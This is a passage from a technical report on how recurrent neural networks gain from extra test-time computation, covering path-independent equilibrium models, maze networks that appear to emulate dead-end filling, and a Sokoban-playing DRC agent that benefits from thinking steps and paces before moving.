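*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general account of the gain. The paper defines a network as path independent if, for a given input, it settles into the same steady behaviour from any starting state. This behaviour is usually a fixed point, a state that another iteration leaves unchanged, but it can also be a repeating cycle.

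Two simple rules illustrate the difference. If a program repeatedly replaces z with z + 1, the result depends on where it started and how many steps it took. If it replaces z with (z + 1)/2, a start at 0 gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and a start at 9 gives 5, 3 and 2. Both sequences get closer to 1 with every step. Anil and colleagues proposed that networks that fit their training problems in a path-independent way are better able to use extra iterations on harder ones.

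To measure the property, they ran a network on one input until it settled, ran it again on the same input starting from the settled state of a different input, and compared the directions of the two final states. A score of 1 means that the directions match. On 13×13 mazes, a network scoring 1.00 solved every maze and one scoring 0.32 solved 87%. On 64-bit prefix sums, a network scoring 0.99 had an accuracy of 100% and one scoring 0.62 had an accuracy of 67%. The researchers then searched for starting states that would make the networks give wrong answers. They reduced the accuracy of both low-scoring networks to zero but could not reduce the accuracy of the high-scoring ones.

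This correlation could have another cause, so Anil and colleagues also intervened in the training. They retrained 12 prefix-sum networks, either starting half of the examples from random noise or varying the number of iterations. Each change raised path independence and accuracy on longer strings, while a penalty on path independence lowered both. Some networks trained with only five layers of computation performed poorly at that depth but perfectly after many more iterations. The explanation for this very large gain involves convergence, without any comparison of candidates.

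Path independence also helps explain why recall matters so much. If a network receives the puzzle only in its starting state and reaches the same final state from every starting state, it must give the same answer to every puzzle. It can avoid this by having several fixed points and starting near the right one. But *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) argues that what a network learns about choosing between fixed points at one input size largely fails to transfer to another. The paper's networks without recall scored 0% on prefix sums in every configuration. It also says that recall alone does not guarantee stable fixed points, because where the puzzle re-enters the block matters too.

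Bear and colleagues built convergence into the design. They found that the layers of an ordinary block tend to amplify the features, which can then grow with each iteration until the numbers overflow. Their version limits the block so that it brings any two states φ₁ and φ₂ closer together:

‖r(φ₁, x) − r(φ₂, x)‖ ≤ K ‖φ₁ − φ₂‖, with K < 1.

A standard theorem then guarantees that repeated updates converge to a single fixed point for each puzzle. The limit K must be only slightly below 1, because a network that converges too quickly will stop before information has spread across the whole puzzle.

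### How dependable the effect is

The best published accuracies overstate how often training produces networks like these. Bansal and colleagues excluded runs that failed to reach 99% accuracy on the training set, which removed about half of the chess networks and one in five of the maze networks with recall. Their prefix-sum networks were also large, with 400 features at each position. When Bear and colleagues trained 30 networks of the same type with only 32 features, two exceeded 90% accuracy on 512-bit strings, compared with 28 out of 30 with the limit on K.

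The limit did not solve every problem. When Bear and colleagues trained their networks on 9×9 mazes, many learned trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes, so the researchers trained on 17×17 mazes instead. On chess, their networks reached about the same ceiling as Bansal and colleagues'. They also tried the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest of a vast number of possible tours through a set of cities. Networks trained on 15 cities had learned something that extends to larger problems, since their tours through 30 cities had an average length of 6.0, compared with 15.0 for random tours. But they did worse than the rule of always going to the nearest unvisited city, which never looks beyond the next city and gave an average of 3.5.

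Palma, Santos and Dias (2025), in *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks*, found no apparent benefit from extra iterations in these games, which simulate battles on a hexagonal grid and are unrelated to the board game Hex. They used AlphaZero's method to train a network with recall on 5×5 maps, then tested it on maps of up to 12×12. Its win rate dropped as the maps grew, and an ordinary feedforward network did better. Training was very short, at 1,100 steps compared with AlphaZero's 700,000, so the network may never have learned a method that more iterations could extend. Palma and colleagues also suggest that a partial solution to a large maze is directly useful for finishing it, while strategy games may not divide into parts so neatly.

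*DART*, which has the most recent results, shows how much performance depends on the details of training. Its networks all have recall but are smaller than Bansal and colleagues'. With standard training on 9×9 mazes, they solved an average of 74% of 31×31 mazes, though one run solved nearly all of them and another only about 48%. Training with the progressive loss gave a similar average, 75%. The paper's own method reached 99.9%. It adds noise to the correct solutions used in training and trains a second network, the critic, to distinguish these noisy solutions from the first network's answers. The first network then learns to produce answers that the critic rates highly. A much simpler change, which only softens the targets so that the network is not trained to be completely certain, reached 98.2%.

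The same paper found severe overthinking on chess. With standard training, accuracy fell from 80.8% at iteration 30 to 0.9% at iteration 50. In a sample of 512 puzzles, the network had the correct move at some iteration for 85% of them, but at the final iteration for none. The critic raised peak accuracy to 84.8% but did not prevent the collapse, while the progressive loss kept accuracy at about 83.5% through iteration 50.

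Running these networks for longer can produce large gains on prefix sums and mazes, and with the right training the gains are fairly repeatable. But two runs with the same design and training data can differ by 50 points on larger mazes, so a result from one trained network is weak evidence about the design as a whole. *DART* attributes the remaining weakness on chess and Sudoku to the lack of explicit mechanisms for verification, structured exploration and backtracking. Although the designers didn't build these in, a trained block could still have learned some form of them, and accuracy curves alone cannot show whether it has.

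## A maze network that fills in dead ends

Recurrent networks trained on 9×9 mazes can solve far larger ones, but their accuracy does not show whether they compare routes. Knutson and colleagues retested two published networks on kinds of maze that earlier studies had left out. They found that one, DT-Net, gives almost exactly the same answers as a simple procedure called dead-end filling, including its mistakes. Dead-end filling does better with more steps and works on loop-free mazes of any size, but it never compares routes.

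### Closing dead ends, round by round

A dead end is an open cell with only one open neighbour. Each round of dead-end filling closes all dead ends at once, except the start and the goal. The procedure then repeats, because closing a cell can turn its neighbour into a new dead end. In the maze below, # is a wall, S is the start, G is the goal and the dots are the path between them. Each digit is an open cell off the path and gives the round in which the procedure closes it.

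```
S . . 6 5 4 3
# # . # # # 2
1 2 . . . # 1
# # 4 # . # #
1 2 3 # . . G
```

Round 1 closes the three cells at the tips of the side corridors. Round 2 closes the cells next to them, which completely fills the two-cell corridor on the left of the middle row. Round 4 closes the last cell of the four-cell corridor below it, and round 6 closes the last cell of the six-cell corridor at the top right. After that, every remaining cell except S and G has two open neighbours, so further rounds change nothing.

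The number of rounds depends on the longest dead end, measured from its tip back to the path. The length of the path has no effect, so a long winding corridor without side branches would need no rounds. Larger mazes tend to have longer dead ends, so they tend to need more rounds. Letting the network run for more rounds before reading its answer would therefore raise its accuracy, and it would solve the hardest mazes last.

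Dead-end filling closes a cell or leaves it open depending only on the cell's immediate neighbours, and the cells left open form the path. This works because a maze without loops has exactly one route between any two cells. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains that pruning eventually removes every cell off that route. It is debatable whether eliminating cells is a kind of search, but the procedure never proposes a path or evaluates alternative plans or answers.

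The procedure fails on mazes with loops. If the one wall in the middle row became an opening, the six-cell corridor would become a second route to the same part of the path, taking eight steps where the original takes four. Every cell on both routes would have at least two open neighbours, so the procedure would fill in neither route and the final answer would contain both. The procedure also never removes a loop that leads nowhere, such as the ring that would form if opening the wall at the left edge of the fourth row joined the two left-hand corridors.

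### Larger mazes, different starts and loops

DT-Net is the maze network with recall that Bansal and colleagues trained using the progressive loss. PI-Net, from Anil and colleagues, is an implicit network. It has no set number of iterations. A numerical solver looks for a fixed point, and the network computes its answer from that point. Both networks have about 780,000 weights and were trained on 9×9 mazes that had no loops and always started in a dead end.

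Knutson and colleagues first varied size alone, using 100 mazes at each of ten sizes from 9×9 to 99×99. Given 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved all 1,000 mazes, including those with 121 times the area of a training maze. Extra iterations usually helped and never lowered accuracy. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes but did worse above 59×59, and its accuracy was the same after 1,000 iterations as after 3,000.

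PI-Net's results also depended heavily on the solver. Knutson and colleagues found that PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze when the solver was limited to 40 stored states, which seems to have been the original setting. They raised the limit to 1,000 for their tests. The weights were the same in both cases, so a researcher who had kept the old setting would have blamed the network for a limit in the solver.

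Next, they placed the start at random, so that it could have up to four open neighbours. This does not change the outcome of dead-end filling. If S moves to the crossing in the middle row of the maze above, where four corridors meet, the procedure takes eight rounds instead of six and again leaves exactly the path. But DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72, and PI-Net's fell to 0.94. More iterations did not restore the lost accuracy.

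The 0.72 accuracy overstates how well DT-Net does outside dead ends, because some of the random starts were still in dead ends, where it makes no errors. If a quarter of the starts had been in dead ends, for example, its accuracy on the rest would have been about 0.63. Knutson and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as the number of open neighbours rose from one to four.

For the third test, they added loops by turning each wall between neighbouring cells of the underlying grid into an opening with probability p. Both networks failed on any maze with a loop, and running them past 30 iterations changed nothing. Accuracy therefore fell about as fast as loops appeared. A maze built on an N×N grid has (N − 1)² walls whose removal would create a loop, so the share of mazes without any loop is

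(1 − p)^((N − 1)²).

A loop-free 9×9 maze image has a 5×5 grid underneath and 16 walls whose removal would create a loop. If each wall is removed with probability p = 0.04, about 52% of the mazes still have no loop, so a network that solves only loop-free mazes can solve at most about 52% of them. A 99×99 maze has 2,401 of these walls, and even at p = 0.001 only 9% of mazes have no loop.

The loop test may be unfair, because the networks learned to draw the only path from start to goal, and a maze with two routes has no such path. Knutson and colleagues call the task ill-posed in this case, though they add that a person might sensibly reinterpret it as finding the shortest path, or any path. The published version of their study counts any valid path of minimal length as correct, so the networks were not marked wrong merely for choosing another equally short route, and DT-Net failed because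 it left the loops in.

DT-Net's success on mazes with 121 times the training area did not reveal either weakness. Placing the start at a junction seems like a much smaller change than enlarging the maze from 9×9 to 99×99, but it did far more harm. The earlier studies had made mazes harder only by enlarging them, and DT-Net handled that change perfectly.

### The same mistakes

The surviving loops suggested that DT-Net fills in dead ends, so Knutson and colleagues wrote a program that does this and compared its output with DT-Net's on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops. The outputs matched on 98.8% of the mazes.

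When DT-Net matches dead-end filling on a loop-free maze, the match doesn't show which method it uses, because the maze has only one correct answer and every successful solver produces it. Mazes with loops are much more informative, because dead-end filling gets them wrong in a particular way. A network that looked for the shortest route would mark a single path through these mazes, so its output would differ from that of dead-end filling every time. DT-Net reproduced dead-end filling's wrong answers almost perfectly across the range of sizes and loop frequencies. This is strong evidence that the network doesn't compare routes, at least on mazes like these.

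It is less clear what PI-Net has learned. On mazes that are large or have many loops, its answers often look like those of dead-end filling with a few stretches of corridor missing. Its score was low because an answer counts as a match only if every pixel agrees. Knutson and colleagues think that PI-Net, too, has learned to approximate dead-end filling, but less successfully.

They suggest that the failures on loops may be a case of goal misgeneralisation, like that of Hubinger and colleagues' imagined agent, which seeks red things instead of doors. In loop-free mazes, removing dead ends and finding the shortest path give identical results, so training could not favour one over the other. But a network that only removes dead ends does not have to represent any goal.

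### Matching answers and matching steps

DT-Net's failures on mazes with loops fit the conclusion that it has learned dead-end filling, because that procedure fails on the same mazes. But DT-Net also often fails on loop-free mazes that start at a junction, which dead-end filling solves. Knutson and colleagues therefore say that DT-Net has learned dead-end filling only approximately, and they claim close agreement only for mazes that start in a dead end.

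The errors may come from a shortcut that always worked in training. If the start is always a dead end, its one open neighbour is always on the path, so a network can mark that neighbour as correct without checking further. When the start has several open neighbours, the same shortcut would also mark side branches. In the examples that Knutson and colleagues show, mistakes often fall in the start cell or right beside it, and the share of failures hardly changes with maze size, as one would expect from a local fault. But they found no consistent pattern, and this explanation does not account for some answers that were missing large parts of the path.

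Knutson and colleagues say that a network "emulates" an algorithm when the two give the same final answers. The network may still reach those answers in a different way. For example, a program that closed one side corridor completely before starting on the next would leave the same cells open as one that worked on all corridors at once, but its intermediate steps would be different. A stronger standard would require the network and the algorithm to match step by step. Knutson and colleagues cite *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms* (Schwarzschild, McLeish and colleagues, 2023) as giving some evidence that DT-Net meets this standard.

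In 2023, a researcher at the AI safety organisation FAR AI retrained Bansal and colleagues' maze network and plotted its output over 40 iterations on a 33×33 maze. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* reports that the network seems to mark dead ends as negative and the start and goal as positive, then spread both marks along the corridors. A junction gets a mark only once all but one of its branches have one. It becomes negative if those marks are all negative, and positive otherwise. The researcher inferred this method from the plots and only afterwards learned that it had a name.

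This account differs from plain dead-end filling because a positive mark also spreads outwards from the start and the goal. If DT-Net does the same, the mark could spread into side branches when the start has several neighbours, which would explain errors near the start. However, the account rests on one researcher's interpretation of one maze. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes a similar recurrent maze network more simply. At each step, that network seems to discard every position with only one remaining neighbour, except the start and the goal.

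An experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that the internal computation is more complicated than either description. They took a released network with DT-Net's design and training and ran it on 32 mazes of each size. The network solved every 9×9 maze at every iteration from 25 to 120. For each pixel, they recorded the last iteration at which the network's answer changed, which averaged 6.2 in 9×9 mazes and 19.7 in 33×33 mazes. When they ran the network again and froze each pixel's internal state at that iteration, it solved none of the 9×9 mazes.

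Dead-end filling would still work if each cell were frozen once its answer was final, because the cell only has to stay closed or open. In the network, however, a pixel's state must keep contributing something after its visible answer has settled. Zhou and colleagues stress that the test used only one trained network and few mazes. The output head also reads a small neighbourhood around each pixel, so freezing a pixel's state does not completely fix its answer. Still, the result is a reason to take "emulate" in its weaker sense.

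### Correct answers without a fixed point

Dead-end filling stops when no dead ends remain. Bansal and colleagues thought that their networks also settle at a fixed point, and that this explains why they can run for thousands of iterations without losing the answer. Knutson and colleagues checked this by running DT-Net for 3,400 iterations on loop-free mazes and examining its internal states over the last 400.

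They treated the states as a cloud of points and used a technique from topology to count the clumps and the holes in them. A network at a fixed point produces one clump with no hole. If the state alternates between two values, which is called a two-point cycle, there are two clumps. They also found two-loop cycles, in which the state jumps between two rings and moves around each of them.

DT-Net settled at a fixed point on 15 of the 100 mazes of size 9×9 and on none of the larger ones. It ended in a two-point cycle on 79 of the 9×9 mazes and on 88% to 100% of the mazes at each size from 19×19 to 59×59. On most of the remaining mazes, it ended in a two-loop cycle or something similar. An earlier version of the study reported more two-loop cycles, up to 25%, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but two-point cycles were the most common outcome in both versions.

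DT-Net still gave correct answers while alternating between two internal states. Many different internal states can lead to the same answer, and training scores only the answer. For example, if a program starts with z = 3, repeatedly replaces z with −z and reports z², its state alternates between 3 and −3 forever, but its output is always 9. DT-Net's output head similarly seems to map its two states to the same answer.

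PI-Net reached a fixed point on every maze in this test and still made errors on the 69×69 ones, while DT-Net kept alternating between two states and made none. Reaching a fixed point is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for solving larger mazes, and Knutson and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and whether a network ended in a fixed point or a cycle. In practice, programs often stop iterating when the state stops changing, which never happens in a two-point cycle.

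The alternation might also help explain why freezing pixels is so harmful, since a frozen pixel would stop switching while its neighbours continued. Neither study tested this.

### Adding loops to the training mazes

If DT-Net fills dead ends because loop-free training mazes never required anything else, then training on mazes with loops should lead it to learn another method. Knutson and colleagues trained networks from scratch on 9×9 mazes, with the probability of opening each wall set at values from 0 to 0.99. They trained DT-Net, an ordinary 30-layer feedforward network for comparison, and IT-Net, a simpler implicit network that replaced PI-Net because the original training code was hard to adapt. They tested every network on 1,000 mazes for each combination of size and loop frequency.

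Raising p from 0 to 0.01 greatly increased overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net, even though by the formula above only about 15% of the 9×9 training mazes would have contained a loop at that setting. Some improvement was inevitable, since most of the test mazes had loops and the training set now resembled them more closely. But in *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes*, Knutson (2025) inferred from the size of the increase that the network had switched to emulating a different algorithm.

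It is unclear what that algorithm might be. As p increased further, overall accuracy continued to rise, but the networks became worse at generalizing to larger mazes. Their answers also became less consistent and harder to match to any known procedure. Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in which mazes the networks solved, except that accuracy fell as the test mazes became less like the training mazes. They concluded that it is hard to say with confidence that any of these networks behaves algorithmically.

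Part of the difficulty is that loops require a different kind of computation. Filling dead ends requires only a count of each cell's open neighbours, while choosing between two sides of a loop depends on how far each one is from the goal. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) shows this difference in a very small learned solver called CRAM. CRAM fills dead ends in single-path mazes until only the solution remains, but it solves none of the mazes with loops. It solves 99.9% of them when given 11 more learned parameters and a hidden layer that stores something like each cell's distance from the goal.

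The most complete extrapolation to larger mazes came from DT-Net trained on mazes without loops, which can be solved without comparing routes. Success on larger mazes was weaker when the training mazes offered a choice of routes and comparing them would have helped. Extrapolation to larger mazes is therefore poor evidence that a maze network compares routes.

Training data alone did not determine which method a network learned. Of the networks trained only on loop-free mazes, IT-Net handled loops best and DT-Net handled larger sizes best. Their ranking therefore depended on whether the test used larger mazes or mazes with loops.

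## A Sokoban agent given time before its first move

In a maze without loops, a network can find the path without comparing routes. Sokoban seems to offer fewer such shortcuts, because the player has to match boxes to targets, choose an order, and avoid pushes that block a later box. A recurrent network trained on this game solves more levels when researchers make it wait before its first move. It also delays on its own by walking in circles, even though every step reduces its reward.

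### Why the first pushes matter

A Sokoban player can only push boxes, one at a time, so a box in a corner is stuck for good, and a box against a long wall can only slide along it. If no free target lies along that wall, the level can no longer be solved. *PACE* (2026), a paper on how often an agent should stop to make a decision, contrasts Sokoban with sliding-tile puzzles, where the player can reverse a mistake.

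An agent that starts with the wrong box may make the level unsolvable within a few moves. Extra computation can't help after that, so it is most useful before the first push.

Guez and colleagues trained their agent by model-free reinforcement learning. The agent tries moves, and training makes a move more likely if it led to more reward than expected. "Model-free" means that the agent, unlike Thinker, has no separate model for predicting what a move will do. It also isn't shown correct solutions. It earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and it loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a fraction of a point for every step. These rewards can encourage hasty moves, since pushing a box onto the wrong target earns a point immediately, even if it makes the level unsolvable.

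A program generates the levels at random. Each is a 10×10 grid with four boxes, four targets and a wall around the edge, which leaves an 8×8 playing area.

### The DRC network

The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent unit with a memory and learned gates that control what enters and leaves the memory. A ConvLSTM arranges this memory as a grid and updates it with convolutional layers like those of the maze networks. In this agent, the grid has 32 channels for each square of the board.

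A DRC(D, N) network has D ConvLSTM layers and runs the whole stack N times for each move. Each run is called a tick. If i stands for the encoded board and s for the memory, DRC(3,3) computes

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

and chooses its move t from the result. The board enters again at every tick, as it does in the maze networks with recall. The memory carries over from one move to the next.

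This memory makes thinking steps possible, because the network updates s each time it receives the same board again. For DRC(3,3), each thinking step adds three ticks, so six steps add 18. That is a small addition to the 90 ticks the network would run during a 30-move solution, but all 18 happen before the first irreversible push.

Distant squares on the Sokoban board can affect each other before the first move even without thinking steps. The network runs nine layers in sequence for every move, enough to carry information across the playing area, and it feeds a summary of the whole board back to every square. The gain from thinking steps therefore can't be explained by information needing more time to travel, as much of the gain from extra iterations was on prefix sums. Tracing a long, winding route could still take more time, though.

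### Forcing the agent to wait

Guez and colleagues made five trained DRC networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. On 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, the networks solved about 5 percentage points more of the levels than without the wait. The weights and levels were the same in both cases, so the difference directly measures the gain from extra computation.

A fully connected LSTM did not improve when given the same extra steps. It is also recurrent, so having a memory and extra time is not enough to produce the gain. But the comparison doesn't establish which property of the DRC is responsible. The LSTM compresses the whole board into a list of 200 numbers instead of keeping a separate memory for each square, and it is much worse at the game. Even a larger version, with three layers repeated three times, solved only 74% of ordinary test levels, compared with 99%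 for DRC(3,3). A network that plays this poorly might have no useful procedure to continue during the extra steps.

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) report the main replication in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, an early version of the study from which this report takes its definition of search. They trained a DRC(3,3) for about two billion game steps and tested it on 50,000 medium levels. It solved 76.6% of them without thinking steps and 81.3% with six. With so many levels, a gain of 4.7 points is far too large to be chance, though it comes from a single network. They tried up to 16 thinking steps on these levels, but accuracy peaked at six and then levelled off or dipped slightly.

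In their later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues write that the solve rate improves by 4.7% when the network receives the first observation ten times, but their original measurements put the peak at six steps. A separate count at six steps gives a similar net gain of 4.64 points, since 6.87% of levels became solvable and 2.23% were no longer solved. The later paper may have combined this result with the ten-step maximum in the experiment by Guez and colleagues.

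In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, a third team, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, about an eighth as long. It did better on both 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels when given up to five thinking steps.

They also trained DRC(9,1), which runs nine layers once per move, and DRC(1,9), which runs one layer nine times. With five thinking steps, DRC(9,1) solved 5.3% more of the medium levels, while DRC(1,9) solved only 0.8% more. Each thinking step adds nine layers of computation in both networks, so the amount of added computation does not determine the gain.

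One possible reason is that DRC(1,9) has already run its layer nine times before the first move and has little left to gain from running it again. In support of this, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once, benefits from thinking steps much as DRC(3,3) does. But DRC(1,9) may just have learned a poorer method, since it solved 84.9% of ordinary levels, while DRC(9,1), the other agent that Bush and colleagues compared, solved 94.2%.

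### What changes when the agent waits

With six thinking steps, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' agent solved about 29% of the levels it had failed without them and failed about 3% of those it had solved, for a net gain of 4.7 points. Newly solved levels outnumbered newly failed ones by three to one. The two numbers would be about equal if waiting only changed the agent's play at random. The agent also found shorter solutions to 19% of all the levels and longer ones to 5%.

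Waiting seems to make the agent less greedy on the levels it solves only after thinking. In one of these levels, the agent without thinking steps first pushes a box one square to the right. By the time it returns to deal with a second box, a third can no longer reach its target. After six thinking steps, it deals with the second box first and solves the level. Across these levels, the agent took longer to get each of the first three boxes onto a target than it did without thinking, although thinking made it faster when averaged over all levels.

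A greedy start may still be a sensible policy. Every step reduces the agent's reward, and quick play solves most levels, so an agent can do well on average by acting fast, even if it occasionally gets stuck.

Extra thinking time does not always help the agent. On one level, it finds the same solution after thinking, except that it starts with a different box and wastes moves walking back for the next one. On another level, from a collection made outside the study, it succeeds with 0 to 16 thinking steps and fails with 32 or more. This resembles the overthinking seen in maze and chess networks.

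### Longer solutions and larger searches

If the agent uses the extra time to work on the level, harder levels should need more of it. To measure difficulty, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues ran A\*, a standard search program, on the same levels. A\* repeatedly picks the position with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining, then generates the positions that can follow it. They estimated the moves remaining by adding up the distances from each box to its nearest target. A\* took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level on one processor.

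The A\* search program gives two measures of a level's difficulty: the length of the shortest solution and the number of positions, or nodes, that the program expanded to find it. Levels that took the agent more thinking steps to solve had, on average, a longer shortest solution. The number of nodes showed only a weak, noisy upward trend as the required thinking steps increased.

A solution can be long even if every step is obvious, whereas a high node count means that many alternatives looked promising under A\*'s heuristic. A procedure that extends a single plan a few squares at a time would need more time for longer solutions, much as dead-end filling needs more rounds for longer dead ends. More alternatives would instead slow a procedure that checks them one after another. On this reading, the results fit gradual construction of a plan better than one-by-one comparison of many plans.

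But the evidence for that reading is weak. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the network and A\* use different heuristics. If so, the node count is a poor measure of how much searching the network would have to do. A\*'s distance estimate ignores whether boxes block each other, so A\* may spend most of its time on positions that a better estimate would rule out immediately. A network that examined several alternatives in parallel would also show a weaker link between the number of alternatives and the time it needs.

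The link between thinking steps and solution length does not hold for DRC(1,1), the smaller network. The levels it solved with more thinking steps did not have longer solutions on average than those it solved with fewer. It can use extra time, but apparently not to find longer solutions.

### A gain that appears early and then fades

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also measured the gain at different points in training by comparing the agent's results with eight thinking steps and with none. A strong gain appeared within the first 70 million steps of training (3.5% of the total). It then kept growing on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Bush and colleagues likewise saw the gain emerge in the first 50 million steps, around when they could first read a well-formed plan from the network's memory.

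An agent that searches can gain less from extra time as it improves, so the decline on medium levels doesn't show that the DRC agent stopped planning and came to rely on habit. In Jones's Hex agents, a bigger search tree also added less after longer training. The DRC agent solved 48% of medium levels after 100 million steps and 77% at the end of training, so it needed help on fewer of them. It had more room to gain on hard levels, where it still failed more than half the time.

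As a second explanation, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues speculate that the agent learns when it needs more time and takes that time by itself. Forced thinking steps would then partly replace computation the agent was going to do anyway. If so, the measured gain understates how much the agent depends on extra computation, because the agent already does some in the run without forced thinking steps.

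### Walking in circles

The agent in the replication could move only up, down, left or right, and had no action for standing still. On some levels it walks back and forth before touching a box, and then solves the puzzle. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this pacing and detect it by looking for cycles, in which the agent returns the game to an earlier state.

Most cycles begin in the first five steps of a level. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues report in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* that the median start is step 4 and the mean is 8.3, so some cycles begin much later. When Garriga-Alonso and colleagues made the agent think for six steps before its first move, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared.

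The researchers then tested whether thinking steps could replace cycles anywhere in a level. They replaced each of the 13,702 distinct cycles they found on the medium levels with the same number of thinking steps. A cycle ends where it began, so the board was the same after either, and only the agent's memory could differ. In 82% of cases, the agent did not start another cycle for at least as many steps as the original had lasted. In at least 60%, it then played exactly as it had after the real cycle for at least 30 steps. In those cases, the cycle seems to have affected the agent's later play only through the time it took.

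In this version of the game, the agent loses 0.1 points for each step, so pacing for six steps loses it 0.6 points. The trained agent already solves 99.3% of the ordinary levels it trains on. Solving a level instead of failing it is worth at most about 26 points: 10 for finishing, 4 for the boxes, and 12 for avoiding up to 120 step penalties. Even if pacing solved every remaining level, it would add less than 0.2 points per level on average. Unless pacing also shortened its solutions, an agent that paced for six steps on every level would lose reward, and it would gain only by saving pacing for levels where extra time is likely to help.

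A simpler explanation for some cycles is that the agent changes its plan. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues built a level where the agent can reach a box by two equally good routes. It takes three steps along one, walks back, and then takes the other. This is also a cycle, but nothing suggests that the agent made it to gain time to compute. Forced thinking would also remove such cycles, because the agent would choose a route before moving. For DRC(1,1), thinking steps removed only about 60% of the cycles, and the researchers suspect that more of its cycles are accidental.

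The cycle replacements fit both explanations, because standing still would also give an undecided agent time to settle on a route. But most cycles begin at the start of a level, when time to think is most useful, and they persist even though every step reduces the agent's reward. It is therefore plausible, though not certain, that the agent learned during training to seek more computation.

If the agent does pace to gain time, it is probably working levels out instead of looking up moves, because extra time would not improve a lookup table's moves and training would penalize the delay. But waiting would increase reward for any procedure that needs several rounds to finish. For example, an agent that closed off dead ends one round at a time, and was penalized for wrong turns, would also earn more by closing them all before it set off. Pacing is therefore weak evidence that the agent compares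 alternative plans while it waits, and researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it does.

### Levels that a network without memory could not solve

Nearly all the results so far come from medium and hard levels, which Guez and colleagues selected because trained agents had failed them. For the medium set, they trained a DRC(1,1) whose memory they reset at every step, so that it had to choose each move from the current board alone. It solved about 95% of ordinary levels. They then generated new levels and kept only those it failed ten times in a row. For the hard set, they took levels from a separate medium collection and kept those that a DRC(3,3) that retained its memory between steps also failed ten times.

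The medium set consists of levels that a small network failed. That network could not carry computation from one step to the next, so this selection may favour agents that can. Thinking steps help only through what the memory carries forward, so they are most likely to help on such levels. The hard set could have a similar bias, because it contains levels that a DRC(3,3) failed with its usual amount of computation.

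The filter alone could not have produced the gain, because the same network solved more of the same levels after waiting, while the LSTM had a memory but gained nothing on medium levels. The filter can distort the size of the gain and how widely it applies. At most about one in twenty randomly generated levels would pass the medium filter. If thinking steps add 4.7 percentage points on those, they contribute less than a quarter of a point across all random levels. Since the replicated agent solves 99.3% of ordinary levels without waiting, the gain there cannot exceed 0.7 points.

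One way to check for bias is to compare a DRC with a ResNet, a feedforward network that works out every move afresh. If medium levels are especially hard for a network without memory, a ResNet should do worse on them than a DRC that is equally good on ordinary levels. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues plotted both kinds of network at many points in training and found that they followed the same curve, though the figures they give match less closely. When each network solved 95.4% of ordinary levels, the ResNet solved 50.0% of medium levels and the DRC 47.9%. When each solved 97.9%, the ResNet solved 59.4% and the DRC 66.6%. The DRC did better in only one of the two comparisons, so a bias towards memory is possible but not obvious.

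*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron et al., 2026) suggests that memory is useful in Sokoban more generally. It compared DRC-like agents that could carry memory from one move to the next with ones that could not, all trained on procedurally generated levels. With about the same computation per move, the agents that carried memory earned more reward at all three computing budgets. They did best with two to four layers, while the others still benefited from 16 at the largest budget. However, the agents were trained separately and none was given extra time, so the experiment supports the value of memory but does not measure the gain from thinking steps.

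The most direct check uses levels that were not filtered by a DRC. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested their agent on 23 published collections, with no thinking steps and with seven different numbers of steps from 2 to 128. Some of the levels have larger boards than the agent trained on, so they also test whether it can handle larger boards. In two of the collections, Sokogen 990602 and Yoshio Automatic, the agent solved only levels no larger than its training boards.

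| Levels | How researchers chose them | Solved without waiting | Effect of thinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random generation | 99.3% | At most 0.7 points possible |
| Medium | A DRC(1,1) without memory failed them | 76.6% | +4.7 points with six steps |
| Hard | A DRC(3,3) also failed them | 42.8% | Gain kept growing during training |
| Sokogen 990602 (78 levels) | Existing collection | 37.2% | +6.4 points with four steps |
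| Yoshio Automatic (52 levels) | Existing collection | 28.8% | +7.7 points with two steps |

The gains in the last two rows are at least as large as the one on medium levels, but they amount to only five and four extra levels. Each gain also comes from the best of eight settings, one of which was no thinking steps, so this method could not have shown a loss. Across all 23 collections, choosing the best setting for each raises the total from 314 to 341 of 1,164 levels, or by 2.3 percentage points. The agent solved more levels in 11 collections, the same number in six, and no levels at all in the other six.

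Where thinking steps helped, two to four were usually enough, though one level in the XSokoban collection needed 128. Because thinking steps also helped on these collections, the gain does not depend on the filter that produced the medium set. However, the collections are too small, and the choice of setting too generous, to estimate how large the gain is elsewhere. It seems to be greatest on levels of intermediate difficulty, since the agent hardly ever fails ordinary levels and solves none in the hardest collections, however many thinking steps it is given.

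## Larger Sokoban levels and what the agent computes inside

The DRC agent trained only on 10×10 levels with four boxes. It handles extra boxes well on boards of that size but does much worse on larger boards. Researchers have since explained much of this difference by examining the network's internal computation. They also found that the network can represent two routes for the same box at once and select one, which the behavioural tests could not have revealed.

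### Extra boxes and larger boards

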